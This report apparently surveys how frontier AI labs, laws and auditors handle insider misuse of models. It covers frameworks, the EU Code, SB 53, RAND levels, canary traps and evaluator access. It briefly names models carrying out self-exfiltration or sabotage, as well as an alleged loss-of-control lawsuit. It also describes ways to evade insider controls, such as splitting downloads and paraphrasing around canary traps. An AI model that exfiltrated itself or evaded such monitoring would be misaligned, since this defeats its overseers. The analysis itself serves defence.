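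A hijacked account can also put the wrong name in a log, because records of its activity would normally point to its owner. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to take over ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the main repository. Separately, in late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had got into Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

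### What the other developers promise

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have each published a framework for managing the risks of their strongest models. The frameworks focus on dangerous capabilities and cover employees only briefly. The table lists these companies' positions from the 2025 versions, alongside more recent statements from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Developer | Public position | What outsiders still can't tell |
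|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders; central records, searched by AI, due January 2027 | How complete the records are, and whether they include staff prompts |
| OpenAI | Monitors all internal deployments that use tools | How well it detects misuse by employees |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels based on RAND's; extra safeguards for high-stakes internal use | How many people have each kind of access |
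| Microsoft | High-risk models protected against most cybercrime groups and insiders; weights limited to core research, safety and security teams | How large those teams are, and what it logs |
| Meta | High-risk models limited to a core research team | How large the team is, and what it logs |
| xAI | Security good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information | How it controls and records its own staff's access |

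Microsoft and Meta promise to limit who has access, which shortens the list of suspects even if the log is poor. xAI's promise is less specific. It published its framework in August 2025, the same month it says it discovered that one of its engineers had copied confidential files.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges security at frontier AI companies to be roughly at RAND's level 3, the first level meant to stop insiders. Anthropic's admission is hard to reconcile with that, unless level 3 is meant to stop only less capable insiders. Outsiders can't settle the question from the companies' frameworks, which describe intentions and categories of control but not the exceptions that insiders exploit.

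### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The Code binds only developers that sign it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that haven't signed must still show that they comply with the Act.

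Appendix 4 of the Code contains the most specific of these rules. Signatories must "protect against insider threats", including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". They should run background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, and train staff to recognise insider threats. They should also restrict the sharing of devices and accounts, use multi-factor authentication, and keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

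A lab that followed Appendix 4 closely would have removed much of the sharing that makes attribution difficult. But the appendix is mainly about protecting weights, and it doesn't expressly call for a log of what employees ask a model.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" and how it protects unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". It must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Developers must send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

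New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially identical text, according to Delaney and colleagues. They point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company has to describe its approach and then follow it.

| Rule | Insiders | Individual access | Logs of staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 4 | Background checks and training | Limits on shared accounts; multi-factor authentication | No express requirement |
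| California, SB 53 | The company describes how it protects weights from them | Left to the company's plan | Left to the company's plan |
| New York, RAISE Act | Substantially as in California | Left to the company's plan | Left to the company's plan |

Holding labs to their own plans can reward vagueness. Suppose one lab promises to log every request to a helpful-only model and misses 1 percent of them, while another promises "appropriate access controls" and logs nothing. The first lab has broken its plan and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the second may have complied fully. The first lab then has a reason to promise less next year.

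OpenAI's documents show how a company can separate commitments made to comply with the law from its other commitments. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its duties in the EU and California, uses the computing thresholds in those laws. Its older *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI says the two together describe what it does, but a regulator might find it harder to enforce a commitment that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

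There are reasons to leave companies this freedom. RAND studied seven US security compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and warned that very strict rules for AI developers could limit innovation and shut out small firms. Legislators who fixed a 15-minute timeout would also have ignored most of the evidence on how people respond to locks. But a legislature could require a result, such as being able to trace each request to one person, without prescribing the method.

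The duty to report incidents is narrow too. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A researcher could copy and sell a model's weights, and the developer might not have to report it under that category until somebody was hurt. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that even the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting.

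Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. The pending FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### RAND's measures for weights and for ideas

RAND's 2024 study of weight security envisaged completely isolated networks for any work involving the weights at level 5, its highest security level. In a newsletter about the study, RAND highlights three steps that developers could take immediately, whatever their level: cut the number of people with access to weights, set up an insider-threat programme, and hire outsiders to simulate attacks.

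A lab also has secrets that an employee could explain to a competitor in conversation, without leaving a log entry. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND levels to these secrets, which are the techniques and know-how that make models better. It cites an estimate that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

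The levels for insights are meant to supplement the levels for weights. The table lists the measures that would do most to limit or identify an insider.

| Level | Main additions for algorithmic insights |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private internal copies of AI tools for testing; software that detects intrusions on key machines |
| 2 | Access based on a person's role; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; a formal process when people leave |
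| 3 | Separate compartments with lists of authorised people; temporary privileges; analysis of user behaviour; no personal devices or removable storage |
| 4 | Two people present for the most sensitive insights; biometric access to high-risk areas; canary traps; mandatory holidays |
| 5 | Government-style clearance; no remote work; nobody works in two of the top compartments |

Compartments limit what one person can give away, and they help investigators by keeping the list of suspects short.

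A canary trap can identify a leaker without any login record. In the usual form, the lab gives each reader a slightly different version of a document. Using two possible wordings in each of 12 places produces 2¹², or 4,096, versions, enough for a lab with 3,000 staff. A full leaked copy then matches one reader. An extract containing only six of the places matches one of 64 patterns, which narrows the search to about 47 people. The trap fails if the leaker paraphrases, and two colleagues who compare copies can find the differences. Even a match doesn't prove that the recipient leaked the document, because someone else may have read it on the recipient's unlocked laptop.

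During a mandatory holiday, a colleague takes over an employee's duties and may notice an irregularity the employee has been hiding. Banks use the same method against fraud.

The experts consulted for the study agreed on levels 1 and 2, and agreed that employees are among the main risks. They disagreed about whether the benefits of the higher levels justify the harm to productivity and openness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend a level for any particular lab. Their list shows what each level would require, but it is based on expert judgement and a literature review, not on data on how many leaks each measure prevents.

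### Asking for counts and logs

The risk-reporting guide by Delaney and colleagues, published in April 2026, is meant to cover what the laws leave open. It calls for a developer to argue that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe, and to address insiders' means, motive and opportunity.

Means refers to what an insider could do with the model that they couldn't do with public models. For motive, a developer would describe its background checks and report how many breaches of security rules had occurred and how many people it had flagged as possible risks. Opportunity, the part closest to individual attribution, includes the staff counts and the statement on logging mentioned earlier, and whether the company searches its logs for anomalies.

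The guide also says that if a change seriously undermines the previous safety argument, the developer should send the regulator a new one within 14 days. Otherwise, it should report every three months. The developer should present the best arguments against its conclusions and explain anything it leaves out, because readers can't otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

Counts are useful because they are hard to make vague. If a company reported that 40 people had access to a helpful-only model in March and 400 in June, a regulator would know to ask about the increase. A lab can more easily satisfy the question about logging without achieving much, since it could truthfully answer that it logs every interaction even if eight people share one key. A better question would be what share of logged requests the lab can trace to one person, and how it knows.

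Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice, and that the usefulness of reports is limited by the regulator's ability to assess them. An agency with a few technical staff might receive several reports every quarter, each with a long technical annex.

### Outside evaluators as insiders

An outside evaluator who tests an unreleased model has much the same opportunities as an employee. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the risks. It was written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google, and draws on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts.

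An evaluator's access to a model can be divided into three levels. At the first, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. At the second, the evaluator can see some of the model's internal workings or fine-tune it. At the third, the evaluator has the weights, architecture and training data. Each step up allows better testing but also makes the evaluator's account more valuable to a thief.

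The developer's records may become less useful as access deepens. Prompts from a first-level evaluator can pass through the developer's gateway under a named account. If a third-level evaluator receives a copy of the weights, anyone holding that copy can use it without going through the developer's systems. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. If every researcher receives an identical file, a leaked file doesn't show whose copy it was.

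Two of the seven risks that Hurel and colleagues identify are directly about credentials. One is credential compromise, where an attacker obtains an evaluator's login, for instance by phishing. The other is access persistence, where access continues after it should have ended. The principles they apply include giving evaluators only the access they need and setting an end date for it. They also assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. This matters because the contractor cases at Anthropic arose where one organisation relied on another's controls.

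Their severity ratings are rough judgements, and they accept that some of the threats are hypothetical. They also found no comprehensive system for publicly reporting misuse of frontier models, so nobody can yet check the ratings against a record of actual incidents.

### What auditors can see

Independent auditors could check a lab's claims without publishing its secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover a whole company, including its internal use of models and its information security. Auditors would see confidential records and interview staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. The second relies less on the company's own statements and is the near-term goal for leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious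 deception by the company.

An auditor could test attribution fairly simply by picking 50 entries at random from a restricted model's log and asking the lab to trace each to a person, with evidence. If the lab succeeds every time, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 6 percent. This test would miss requests that were never logged, so the auditor should also make some requests by unusual routes and check whether they appear in the log.

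In practice, access has been much more limited. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face break-in was carried out by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a more ambitious scheme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work with internal resources such as unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will send a team of six for four months. The announced topics concern how models behave and how that behaviour is monitored, but not whether OpenAI could identify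 an employee who misused a model.

The terms would make that question difficult to study anyway. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused.

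These limits would matter more in a study of insiders than in a test of a model. Colleagues know who shares a login and which team leaves its screens unlocked, but they are unlikely to admit it in a meeting their employer arranged. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Anthropic, which has also promised to embed evaluators, plans to publish a policy proposal on their access, funding and independence by 15 December 2026.

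Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model. They simulated a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for catching this, and more data and computing power could not make up for not having it. The experiment used small, purpose-built models and didn't involve access logs, but an auditor who sees only the log entries a company selects has a similar problem.

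### Confidential reports or public evidence

Delaney and colleagues argue for confidential reports because a description of insider controls can help someone evade them. This is a good argument for hiding the details. If a lab reveals that it investigates any download above 10 gigabytes, a thief can avoid an investigation by downloading nine at a time. Companies rarely publish penetration test results for the same reason.

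It is a weaker argument for hiding everything, because insiders already know a good deal. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers, but gives all its full-time employees the full version. The redactions therefore do little to stop a dishonest employee from learning the plan, and mainly keep it from outside attackers and the public.

Secrecy also keeps customers and outside researchers from comparing companies, and a regulator that receives a poor report in confidence faces little pressure to act on it. Much of what the public knows about access inside OpenAI came from employees who spoke to reporters. California's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, so more may come out in court. Press reports and lawsuits are haphazard ways to learn whether a company can account for the use of its models.

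Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators receive the full one. This division would also suit individual attribution. The public report could contain the number of people at each level of access, the share of sampled requests that the auditor traced to one person, and the date of the last test. Alarm thresholds, names and known gaps would stay in the confidential report. A lab could give ranges for very small groups, so that a foreign intelligence service looking for recruits doesn't learn that only three people have a given level of access.

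A lab could publish that it traced 99 percent of requests to a named person and still have many of the names wrong. If Lee's colleague borrows Lee's key, the gateway traces the request to Lee and the lab counts it as a success. To find such errors, the auditor would have to ask some staff to borrow each other's keys and see whether the lab noticed.
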